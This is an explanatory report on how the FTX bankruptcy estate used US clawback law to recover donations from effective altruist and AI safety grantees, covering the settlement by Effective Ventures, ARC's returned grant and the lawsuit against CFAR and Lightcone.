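# FTX bankruptcy clawbacks from effective altruist and AI safety grantees

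## How can a bankrupt company take back a donation?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money and digital coins and let them trade. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019 and also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm. He was among the best-known donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and in longtermism, the view that the distant future of humanity deserves great weight in such decisions. In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. On 11 November, FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, the part of US law that covers reorganisations. Bankman-Fried resigned the same day, and John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of Enron, replaced him as chief executive. Ray's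 task was to gather whatever the companies owned or could recover and pay it to creditors, most of them customers. In this report, "the estate" means the bankrupt companies under Ray and the trust that later succeeded them.

By then, some of the money had gone to charities and researchers. FTX Foundation, the group's philanthropic arm, had launched a longtermist grant programme called the Future Fund in February 2022. Bankman-Fried was its main funder, and it aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for artificial intelligence worth about $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Most of the total went to 41 awards of at least $500,000, which came to $109 million, while 119 awards below $50,000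 came to about $2 million. Projects linked to universities accounted for more than $13 million.

The fund's staff resigned before the bankruptcy filing. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions" about the integrity of the businesses that funded the grants, and that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. In *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Reynolds (2022) dated the resignation to Thursday, 10 November. ABI's summary gives the 11th, but Reynolds's story was published by shortly after eight that morning, so Thursday is more likely to be correct.

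Grantees still waiting for promised money could at best join the other creditors seeking payment. The estate might ask grantees who had already received their money to return it, which is called a clawback.

### The estate's claims

Bankruptcy law can require even someone who accepted a gift honestly to return it, because the law aims to protect creditors. When a company that cannot pay its debts makes a gift, it is in effect giving away money it owes to other people. If nobody could undo such gifts, an owner who expected bankruptcy could give everything to favoured causes. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, which lawyers call the Bankruptcy Code, therefore gives a "trustee" the power to avoid (undo) certain earlier payments. In a Chapter 11 case, the bankrupt company usually exercises that power itself, through a lawsuit called an avoidance action.

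Much of the early alarm among grantees concerned preferences. A preference is a payment that favours one creditor over the others shortly before bankruptcy, and the estate can recover it even if nobody acted dishonestly. Section 547, in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024), sets out the elements. The debtor must have paid a creditor for an existing debt, while insolvent, within 90 days before the filing, and the payment must have left that creditor better off than a liquidation would have. For FTX, the 90 days reach back to 13 August 2022. The window is a year for insiders, meaning people or companies with close ties to the debtor. The law also presumes that the debtor was insolvent throughout the 90 days, which makes the estate's case easier to prove.

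Preference claims fit gifts poorly, because a donor who simply gives money away owed nothing beforehand, so there is no earlier debt and no creditor. The Justice Department's *Avoidance Powers*, a manual for government lawyers, likewise infers from the statute's wording that a preference requires a creditor, and therefore a credit transaction. Grants paid in instalments are harder to classify. If FTX had signed a binding promise in May to pay a charity in September, the charity would arguably have been a creditor over the summer, and the September payment would have settled an existing debt. Whether a particular grant letter created an enforceable debt depends on its terms and on contract law.

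The larger threat was section 548, which lets the estate recover "fraudulent transfers" that the debtor made in the two years before filing. Despite the name, the recipient may be entirely innocent. The estate can establish its claim in either of two ways.

One ground for recovering a donation is actual fraud. The estate must show that the debtor paid "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Only the payer's intent matters at this stage, so a grantee's ignorance is irrelevant. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars of customer money to cover losses at Alameda, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. The conviction helps the estate but is probably not enough, because defrauding customers is a different act from making a particular grant in order to defraud creditors, and the estate has to connect the two. It might argue, for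 example, that conspicuous giving earned the trust that kept deposits coming in.

The other route, constructive fraud, does not require bad intent. To recover a donation this way, the estate must show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money and was in financial trouble: insolvent at the time or made insolvent by the payment, left with unreasonably little capital, or taking on debts it could not expect to pay. A gift fails the value test almost by definition, so the main dispute is over solvency. The estate cannot rely on a presumption of insolvency here, because that presumption applies only to preference claims under section 547. For a grant made in April 2022, it would have to show what the paying company owned and owed that month, well before customers rushed to withdraw their money.

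Section 548 reaches transfers made in the two years before the filing, back to November 2020, which includes every grant the Future Fund paid. Section 544(b) also lets the estate use the rights that an actual unsecured creditor would have had under state law. Germain notes in *Enhancing the Estate* that the state-law period may be longer than the federal one; four years is common. The extra time mattered little for the Future Fund, which was less than nine months old when FTX collapsed, but it could matter for older FTX gifts.

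Under section 546(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate must sue on any of these claims within two years of the "order for relief", which in a voluntary bankruptcy is the filing itself. FTX filed in November 2022, so its estate had until November 2024. The deadline can be later if a trustee is appointed within those two years, or earlier if the case closes first. A demand letter, in which the estate's lawyers only ask for the money, does not extend the deadline. A possible defendant can agree to extend it by signing a tolling agreement, usually so that both sides can keep negotiating.

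### What a grantee can answer

Good faith, the defense most grantees would raise first, protects a recipient under Section 548(c) only up to the value they gave in return. ABI's *The Trustee's Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of an honest buyer who pays $300,000 for a house that turns out to be worth $1 million, from a seller who then goes bankrupt. The estate can undo the sale, but the buyer has a claim on the house for the $300,000. A charity that received a $300,000 grant paid its donor nothing, so by the same reasoning its good faith protects none of the money.

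The charity's work may not count as value, because the Code defines value as property, or as paying or securing a debt, and section 548(c) requires that the value went to the debtor. A paper on AI safety might be worth a great deal to the world and still leave FTX's customers with nothing. A charity might argue that its good name improved FTX's reputation, but that is hard to price, and it is even harder to show that it benefited the people FTX was defrauding. A grantee that sold FTX something, such as a commissioned report, is in a much better position.

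A grantee with a binding pledge also has a defense on paper, because paying off a debt counts as value. But if the payment fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, the same argument implies that the grantee was a creditor who received a preference. The estate can also challenge the pledge itself, because section 548 covers obligations as well as payments. A company that promised money in return for nothing while insolvent may have incurred an avoidable obligation.

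A more promising defence for many grantees was that their money came from FTX Foundation, a separate nonprofit company that reportedly had not filed for bankruptcy. This raised the question of how FTX's creditors could reclaim a grant that a different organisation had made.

Once the estate has avoided a payment, section 550 lets it recover the money from the first recipient or from "any immediate or mediate transferee" of that recipient, which means anyone further down the chain. *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* (Lowenthal, 2020) describes a simple case in which one entity receives a fraudulent transfer of cash and hands the cash to a third party, who can then be liable. If FTX paid the Foundation and the Foundation paid a charity, the charity is a subsequent transferee, even though the Foundation was not bankrupt. The Senate report on section 550,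 which CustomsMobile reproduces, treats avoiding a transfer and recovering the money as separate steps, so the estate must first establish that the payment into the Foundation was avoidable.

Receiving the money through the Foundation does help the grantee in one respect. Section 550(b) bars recovery from a subsequent transferee that took for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment was voidable. Unlike section 548(c), it does not require the value to have gone to the debtor. A charity with a binding grant agreement could therefore argue that the Foundation owed it the money and that the payment settled the debt, which section 550(b) expressly counts as value. A charity that received a simple gift would have a much weaker argument that it gave value. The estate might argue that the Foundation was only a conduit with no real control over the cash. If a court agreed,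 the charity would be treated as the first recipient and lose the protection of section 550(b). A defendant in one of the estate's lawsuits later raised the point about the Foundation.

The estate may also have to trace the money. Fox Rothschild's *Conflicting Opinions on Whether Immediate or Mediate Transferees Must Exercise Control* (2020) explains that courts disagree about whether a later recipient must have received the very property that the debtor transferred. One court held that being a transferee of the first recipient is enough. Under the stricter view, the estate would have to follow FTX's dollars through the Foundation's accounts. That could be laborious, because Future Fund grants did not all come from the same source. Some came from the Foundation, some apparently came directly from Alameda or another bankrupt company, and the fund's staff had mentioned donor-advised funds as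 another possible source. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity whose donor recommends the grants. If FTX paid an employee a fair salary and the employee put part of it into such a fund, the estate may have no ground for undoing the salary payment, because it was made in exchange for work. If the estate cannot avoid that payment, section 550 gives it nothing to recover from the grantee.

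Congress has also written an exception for charities, but it doesn't cover gifts from companies such as FTX and Alameda. Bankruptcy Practice's *Immunity for Charitable Gifts* describes the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 as barring trustees from challenging good-faith charitable contributions as fraudulent transfers. The Act's text is narrower. Its definition of "charitable contribution" covers only gifts by "a natural person", and it protects a gift to a qualifying charity only if the gift was no more than 15 per cent of the donor's gross annual income or, if larger, matched the donor's usual practice. The exception also applies only to constructive fraud, so even a human donor's gift loses protection if the estate proves actual intent to defraud. Section 544(b)(2) contains a matching exception for state-law claims, with the same limits.

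Grantees outside the United States could also dispute the Delaware court's jurisdiction, or wait for the estate to enforce an American judgment abroad. Enforcement abroad is expensive enough to make sense only for large sums.

### A $500,000 grant

An invented case shows how these rules combine. On 5 July 2022 Alameda sends $500,000 to FTX Foundation, and on 12 July the Foundation sends it to a small AI safety charity. By 11 November the charity has spent $300,000 on salaries and $60,000 on rent and computing, has passed $40,000 to an outside researcher, and has $100,000 left. Nobody at the charity suspected anything.

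The preference claim fails because both payments came before 13 August and Alameda owed the Foundation nothing. Even if the Foundation were both an insider and a creditor, so that the one-year window applied, section 550(c) would stop the estate from collecting from a charity that was not itself an insider.

The estate's remaining option is section 548. It must show that the $500,000 was Alameda's property, and either that Alameda paid with intent to defraud or that Alameda received too little in return and was in financial trouble on 5 July. The estate can easily show that Alameda received too little, since the Foundation gave it nothing. The other points require evidence about Alameda's books or Bankman-Fried's purposes. If the estate succeeds, it must still show that the charity received the money from the Foundation. Bank records will be enough for that unless the court insists on strict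 tracing.

The 1998 exception does not help the charity, because Alameda was a company. Section 548(c) does not help either, because Alameda received no value in return. The charity's best hope is section 550(b). If the Foundation had signed an enforceable agreement in June to pay $500,000, the July payment discharged a debt and the charity has a serious defence. Without such an agreement, for example if the Foundation just sent the money with a friendly email, the charity probably has no serious defence.

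A charity that has spent $400,000 of a $500,000 donation could still face a judgment for the full amount, perhaps with interest. Section 550(a) lets the court order the return of the property itself or of "the value of such property", so the starting figure is what the charity received, not what it still has. FindLaw's text of the section includes an allowance for good-faith recipients who improve the property before returning it, for example by repairing it or paying tax on it, but spending cash on salaries is not an improvement. If the charity held only $100,000, its other donors would have to cover the rest, or the estate would not collect it.

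The estate cannot easily make up the gap from the people whom the charity paid. The staff and the landlord have the section 550(b) defence that the charity may lack, because they took the money honestly and gave labour and office space in return. The outside researcher's $40,000 is probably safe if it was payment for contracted work, but if it was a gift, it is safe only if the charity itself qualifies for protection. The estate can collect the money only once, so if it recovers $200,000 from the Foundation, it can seek no more than $300,000 from everyone else.

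Whether a grantee has already spent the grant does affect bargaining, because a $500,000 judgment against an organisation with $100,000 is worth at most about $100,000 to creditors, minus the cost of winning it.

### Petters and Madoff

Before FTX, two Ponzi schemes that collapsed in 2008 left charities holding money that victims wanted back. Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman, ran one of more than $3 billion, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Bernard Madoff ran the other, which was much larger.

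The risk of a clawback can last for years. In the Madoff case, a New York bankruptcy court allowed the trustee to undo more than $3 million in transfers in November 2019, almost eleven years after the collapse, on the ground of actual intent to defraud, according to ABI's *§ 550*. That ground depends on the payer's state of mind, so a charity has no special defense against it, and the 1998 exception does not apply. In Ponzi cases like Madoff's, courts have often presumed fraudulent intent from the scheme itself, since every payment helps to keep it going. FTX's estate could not count on the same presumption, because FTX was a working exchange that misused its customers' deposits.

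The Petters case led Minnesota's legislature to amend its fraudulent-transfer statute in 2012, after recovery efforts had set the scheme's victims against local charities. The statute now generally exempts a gift to a qualifying charity unless the donor made it within two years before the lawsuit. But a state can't shorten the federal period. Section 548 counts its two years back from the bankruptcy filing, not from the lawsuit, so the estate could still have brought a federal claim over a July 2022 grant to a Minnesota charity until its deadline in November 2024.

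## How did the estate pursue charities, and why did Effective Ventures repay $26.8 million?

In December 2022, about a month after the bankruptcy filing, the estate announced a process through which recipients of FTX money could return it voluntarily. It intended to sue those who did not, "with interest accruing from the date any action is commenced". A commenter quoted that warning from the press release under a post by Molly (2022), who worked on the legal team at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist projects. Because interest would start only when the estate sued, a charity could spend a few months finding a lawyer and working out its position without owing interest for the delay.

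Molly advised grantees to see a bankruptcy lawyer before returning any money and to get a written release of claims in exchange for it, because a charity that wired its grant back without one might later face a second demand. Another commenter thought it premature to return grants from FTX Foundation, which was apparently not bankrupt itself, through a process that the FTX companies ran.

### From the largest gifts to the smallest

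The estate then sent demand letters. The fullest public account of the campaign is *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), written by an examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024 to review the many investigations into FTX. According to the report, Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's main law firm, supplied a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. The firm's lawyers pursued the largest donations first, then the next-largest group, and brought in a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, for the smaller ones.

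The Future Fund's smallest awards show why they worked in that order. Awards below $50,000 averaged roughly $17,000 each, which a lawyer could use up in a few days. Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts further would probably cost more than it recovered, but Cleary did not give the cutoff. Molly, writing shortly after the examiner's report came out, knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. Either the cutoff was very low, or the lawyers sent some letters without intending to sue.

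Much of the work was negotiation, partly to establish that the money had come from FTX. Cleary, citing an earlier report by Ray, wrote that the grants came from a variety of bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' funds with the company's. FTX's public promise to give its Foundation at least 1 per cent of its fee revenue had suggested that the grants came out of earnings. When a charity was less cooperative, the estate's lawyers used Bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets an estate demand documents and testimony without first filing a lawsuit. They asked the court to compel one organisation to comply.

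According to Cleary, the two firms contacted more than 300 non-profits, which had together received over $200 million. The estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court. Cleary published in May 2024 but took the $70 million figure from a Sullivan & Cromwell review dated 15 March, so it is the estate's own count. Sixteen months into the bankruptcy, the estate had recovered about a third of the money from about a sixth of the recipients it had approached. Effective Ventures had announced its $26.8 million in payments three months before the review. If the $70 million includes those payments, as the dates suggest, two linked charities supplied nearly two-fifths of it.

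The estate sued over some donations. One complaint named Bankman-Fried, the FTX Foundation, its former head Nick Beckstead, a former employee called Ross Rheingans-Yoo and several other entities. It alleged that the Foundation and Latona, a Bahamian company that the estate called a "sham non-profit", took more than $71 million from FTX and Alameda accounts to invest in and donate to life sciences companies. The parties settled everything except the claims against Bankman-Fried, so the allegations against the others remain unproven. Wittenberg (2024), in *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*, reported a $16 million settlement that January, most likely of this case. That would be in addition to the $70 million.

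A later deal suggests that the estate would sometimes accept less than the full value of a gift. At the end of October 2024, less than two weeks before its deadline for new lawsuits, the estate asked the court to approve settlements with Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Evolve Bank. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) put their combined value at about $21 million. The charity would return at least $8,574,674 and about 34,000 FTT, a digital token that FTX had issued. CryptoSlate reported from the court filing that the FTX executives Nishad Singh and Caroline Ellison had given the charity 434,500 FTT in December 2021. The charity sold part of the gift for $13,625,161 and allocated $5 million of that to outside grants.

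Subtracting the grants leaves $8,625,161, within about $50,000 of the cash in the settlement. The estate seems to have taken what the charity still had and given up the rest, although it could have sought the full value under section 550. If the court approved the deal, the estate had recovered nearly $79 million from non-profits without suing them, plus whatever others paid after mid-March.

### Effective Ventures settles

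Effective Ventures (EV) consisted of two legally separate charities, EV UK and EV US. Together they held the money and signed the contracts for about a dozen projects that were not organisations in their own right, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. The projects included the careers service 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. When FTX gave money to a project, the legal recipient was the charity that housed it, so a claim over one project's grant also threatened the charity's other projects.

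EV also had close ties to the donor through two of its trustees: Beckstead, the Foundation's chief executive, and William MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Neither took part in EV's decisions about FTX after the collapse. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that EV had counted on millions more from FTX over the coming years, and that in 2022 some projects had spent money that the Foundation had promised but never sent.

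In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had settled with the estate and paid it $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its Foundation in 2022.

The following May, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, reported in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that EV UK had returned $4,246,503.16. Habryka, who runs another FTX grantee, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether this conflicted with the much larger figure of $26,786,503. The two figures are consistent because the Commission examined only EV UK. Subtracting EV UK's repayment from the total leaves $22,540,000 for EV US.

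*FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) supports the subtraction. It reported in November 2023 that the estate had asked the Delaware court to approve a settlement in which EV US would pay more than $22.5 million. A commenter in Habryka's thread, citing the motion, put the 2022 transfers to EV US at $22.54 million, which rounds to the same figure. The remaining variation comes from currency and rounding. EV UK's accounts listed its payment as £3,340,021, while a spokesperson told Civil Society that it was $4.3 million (*Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*, 2024).

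### Why pay in full?

EV has not published its legal reasoning, and the Charity Commission wrote only that EV UK settled after taking independent legal advice. The terms of the US settlement, as commenters in Habryka's thread described them from the motion, suggest more about why EV settled. Besides the $22.54 million in 2022, FTX had sent EV US about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018. The estate in effect gave up the 2018 and 2019 money in return for all of the 2022 money.

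Each side seems to have conceded the claims it would probably have lost. EV US had little defence for the 2022 grants, because they were recent gifts. The 2018 transfers were too old for a federal claim, and the same commenter thought they were probably not recoverable under state law either. The estate would also have had to show that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018. EV US returned about 89 per cent of what it had received, counting the older transfers.

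The commenter also suggested that EV US may have expected to end up with more money by fighting the claims, but decided that the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. A charity that depends on donations would have struggled to publicly defend contesting the claims of people who had lost their savings. EV US could have had both motives.

Repaying every dollar from 2022 was still expensive by the standards of the Madoff case. Another commenter under Molly's 2022 post noted that Madoff's trustee had used 95 per cent as a benchmark for settling with good-faith recipients, and had accepted about 58 per cent from the charity Hadassah to keep a non-profit hospital open. At the 95 per cent rate, EV US would have saved about $1.1 million. Instead of giving a discount, the estate dropped claims with a face value of $2.7 million, though they were worth much less if they were as weak as they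 look.

Full repayment probably also protected those to whom EV US had passed on some of the FTX money. According to the commenter in Habryka's thread, the estate said in the motion that suing many of the smaller recipients would be uneconomical, and acknowledged that they might have additional defences, probably those in section 550(b). Since an estate can recover the same transfer only once, the FTX estate should have had nothing left to claim from anyone who had received 2022 money through EV US.

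According to EV's announcement, it paid the estate entirely with funds that had come from FTX or that it "allocated to pay the settlement with the knowledge and support of their original donor". It used no new donations, and Robinson said in Habryka's thread that EV would not use money that donors other than FTX had already given to a specific project. EV UK had set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX funds soon after the collapse, enough to cover its own share. EV US probably needed outside help. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying, which is plausible because it was EV's largest donor, but EV did not name the donor.

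### What investigators looked at

EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Robinson wrote that EV wanted to prepare for possible legal action, show the Charity Commission that it was being proactive, and find out whether anyone in an influential position had been involved in wrongdoing. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and project leaders, had known of Bankman-Fried's fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

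The finding concerns only knowledge of a crime, and leaves open whether people at EV missed or played down other warning signs about Bankman-Fried. Outsiders cannot check it because EV has kept the details private, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who spoke to the investigators. It would also have done little to defeat the estate's claims.

EV UK reported the FTX bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022. A month later, the Commission opened a statutory inquiry into whether the charity's assets were at risk and how its trustees had managed conflicts of interest. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They had set the FTX money aside and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects an organisation that has to handle money it suspects is criminal.

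The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run before the collapse. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, and the two trustees with FTX roles had created "a lack of clarity" about which organisation they were acting for. The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and staff had not consistently followed its financial policies. The Commission nevertheless found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) described this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is fair but leaves out the criticism. The Commission took no part in the settlement, so its report doesn't show whether EV UK had to repay the money or paid the right amount.

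### Breaking up Effective Ventures

EV announced its break-up alongside the settlement. Every project would become an independent organisation, and EV would take on no new projects. Robinson later explained that most of the projects wanted to leave, and that separating them would stop one project's legal or financial trouble from spreading to the rest. A single charity holding everyone's money was also a more attractive target for lawsuits. The projects differed in how much risk they would accept, and trustees who divided their time among a dozen projects could not supervise each one properly.

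EV expected the process to take one to two years. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, left on 31 August 2024. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists four more departures: the Centre for the Governance of AI in November 2024; the research group Forethought in February 2025; 80,000 Hours in March 2025; and Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers, in April 2025. 80,000 Hours moved from EV into a non-profit company and a registered charity, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025).

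CEA has taken longest to leave EV. It merged with EA Funds, a grantmaking project, in July 2025 while both were still inside EV. Zach and Oscar (2026) confirmed in *Building sustainable momentum* early the next year that the merged organisation was the last project left in EV, and they hoped it would leave in early to mid-2026. A reader asked why it would leave when it had EV to itself. Zach and Oscar replied that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in each country, while the new structure would need only one.

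EV UK has also pushed back its expected closing date. In the accounts to June 2023, quoted in Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale*, the trustees expected the charity to wind down "in 2025 or beyond". In the accounts to June 2025, filed in February 2026 according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, they wrote "in 2026 or beyond". By then they had sold Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford that EV UK bought in 2022, for £6 million, after writing £8.6 million off its value.

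### Pledges and payments elsewhere

Other recipients also promised to return money, but their announcements don't show whether they paid, how much, or when. Stanford University said it would return its FTX gifts in full. In its lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents, the estate put those gifts at more than $5.5 million and alleged that Joseph Bankman, a Stanford law professor, had directed the money there to "curry favor" with the university. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, pledged to return $1.6 million. The evidence for EV's repayment is stronger, because a regulator reported the British payment and EV announced the American one after the estate had described its terms to the court.

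The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making advanced AI systems act as their designers intend, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside while the bankruptcy proceeded, and reserved the right to change its mind if, for example, customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses, but did not say how much it had deducted.

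ARC considered its own decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on work they would not have started without FTX.

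## What happened to AI safety groups that did not simply repay?

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, about five times as much as ARC. It is best known for a short statement from May 2023, signed by several AI executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the Delaware court for a subpoena against the Center. It wanted information about the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). A binding promise in such a contract might have supported either a defence for the Center or a preference claim against it.

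The estate told the court that the Center had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). The estate said that a phone call on 22 August and emails in early October did not produce the accounting. It then sent a formal request on 10 October, heard nothing, and went to court fifteen days later. The Center had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment when the story appeared, so this is only the estate's side. Declining to hand over records is also different from refusing to repay, and a lawyer might well advise a client to keep quiet while the estate was still deciding whether to sue.

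It is unclear whether the court granted the subpoena or whether the Center repaid anything. The estate had reached more than 50 settlements with non-profits by March 2024, so a quiet settlement with the Center is plausible. The estate may also have let the matter drop. If so, the November 2024 deadline has probably protected the Center, unless it signed a tolling agreement, as Molly's *the ftx bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. The estate could have tried to extend the deadline for everyone, but apparently did not.

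### The suit against CFAR and Lightcone

Much more is known about Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where AI safety researchers publish and argue. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor in 2022, so it legally received grants meant for Lightcone, just as EV did for its own projects.

The estate sued on 13 May 2024, six months before its deadline. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists five FTX companies as plaintiffs in case 24-50066. The defendants were CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., FTX Foundation, and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, which had bought a Berkeley hotel called the Rose Garden Inn. The docket classifies the suit as a claim to recover fraudulent transfers under section 548, along with "other" money or property. It does not list a preference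 claim, although at least $2 million of the payments fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy. That fits the view that a gift is not a payment to a creditor and so cannot be recovered as a preference.

One of the defendants, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., had never done anything, and its largest transaction was a $50 deposit into its own bank account. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had incorporated it for future projects. The working organisation was still legally part of CFAR. Any substantial payment would have to come from CFAR, the hotel company or a donor.

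The estate alleged these transfers, all in 2022:

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | Grant to CFAR |
| 13 July and 18 August | $500,000 each | Deposit for the hotel, sent to a title company |
| 8 July and 20 September | About $400,000 together | Further payments to CFAR |
| 3 October | $1.5 million, in ten transfers | General support for Lightcone |

The total is about $4.9 million. The $400,000 is what remains after subtracting the other payments from the total.

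Some press coverage made the sum look larger. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) gave the same $4.9 million, made up of the March grant and 14 later wires worth $2.9 million, but described the $1 million hotel deposit as "additional". The deposit was already part of that total, because its two payments, the ten transfers in October and one wire each on 8 July and 20 September make 14, and the amounts fit too. Habryka's figures, about $4 million in grants plus the $1 million deposit, give nearly the same total.

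The Guardian correctly put the total at "almost $5m", but reported that the court filings alleged the money was "used to bankroll the purchase" of the hotel. The estate made narrower allegations about the hotel. It tied $1 million to the deposit, and alleged "upon information and belief" that a material portion of the October grant had gone to fund Lightcone and to buy and renovate the hotel. Lawyers use that phrase for what they suspect but can't yet prove. The estate also alleged that a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped create Skype, had lent Lightcone $20 million, enough to cover the $16.5 million price and $3.5 million of repairs.

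If the loan covered the whole price, Lightcone did not need FTX's grants to buy the hotel. Habryka told a reporter that "no FTX funds were used in the purchase". But a group that receives $1.5 million for general support can spend its other money on a building. Habryka later wrote that FTX never gave money directly for the venue, now called Lighthaven, but had encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively".

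### The missing deposit

The two sides disagreed most sharply about the $1 million deposit. The estate said it was a loan that Lightcone was supposed to repay once it had financing for the hotel. The money came from an account belonging to North Dimension, an Alameda company, and the estate had no record of repayment.

According to Habryka, Lightcone never owned the deposit and could not repay it, because the title company still had it. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and the deposit was due back to FTX at about that time. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. Habryka's contacts there were gone, and the title company got no answer at North Dimension's usual address. After a few weeks, the title company asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on what contact details it had. Habryka was "very frustrated" that the estate had still not collected the money by June 2024.

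This account is believable for the first few weeks, when FTX was in chaos. It is harder to see why $1 million would sit unclaimed for another year and a half while the estate pursued far smaller sums. The unanswered letters may partly explain this, since the estate could have learned where to look from a single phone call with Lightcone. If the deposit was legally a loan to Lightcone, though, Lightcone might have owed the money wherever the cash was. It is unclear who eventually received the cash.

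### Unanswered letters and a refused offer

The estate alleged that CFAR ignored it for months in 2023 and responded only after the estate filed a motion for information that October. Habryka largely conceded the point. Everyone Habryka consulted advised getting a lawyer before talking to the estate, because the money was already spent and a lawsuit or a complicated settlement was likely. Habryka then spent several months choosing one, and asked each bankruptcy lawyer during the search how to treat the letters.

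Habryka recalls that the lawyers all recommended waiting. They doubted that the estate could settle yet, and warned that it would use anything Lightcone told it against Lightcone. Habryka came to regard the advice as "kind of a mistake". He added that a lawyer's instructions are a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty about having followed them.

The advice had a drawback, because creditors who wrote to a charity and heard nothing for months had little reason to think it wanted to return their money. A lawyer could have sent a holding reply without revealing anything about Lightcone's finances. But Lightcone had no money to make an attractive offer, so a prompt reply might only have started the argument sooner.

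By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent nearly all of the $4 million on its websites and on an office space for researchers in Berkeley. It finished paying for the hotel renovation in early 2023, ran out of cash, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year. Habryka asked its two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for any settlement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

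Lightcone nevertheless offered the estate roughly $700,000 to $900,000. According to Habryka, the offer was a large part of Lightcone's assets and cash, and more than it had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate refused and made no counter-offer.

The offer was between 18 and 23 per cent of the grants, whereas EV had repaid in full. One commenter on Habryka's account asked whether CFAR and the hotel company had also made offers, or whether accepting this one would have required the estate to give up its claims against them too. If one payment was to release all three, Lightcone's lack of money was a weak reason for the estate to accept so little. Habryka declined to answer because he feared losing legal privilege over the defence.

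The hotel was apparently Lightcone's most valuable asset, but it may not have been worth much to the estate. Lightcone had spent about $22.5 million buying and renovating it, and owed $20 million of that to Tallinn's company. A mortgage lender is normally paid first if a borrower has to sell. Unless the estate could show that its own money had gone into the building, it would have been competing for whatever was left after the loan was repaid.

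### The motion to dismiss

On 21 June 2024 the parties agreed to give the defendants more time to respond to the complaint. The defendants later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had never belonged to the estate.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough for the plaintiff to win. Lightcone therefore had to show that the estate's allegations were insufficient even if true. It could not get the case dismissed by showing that it had spent its grants honestly or that the title company still had the deposit.

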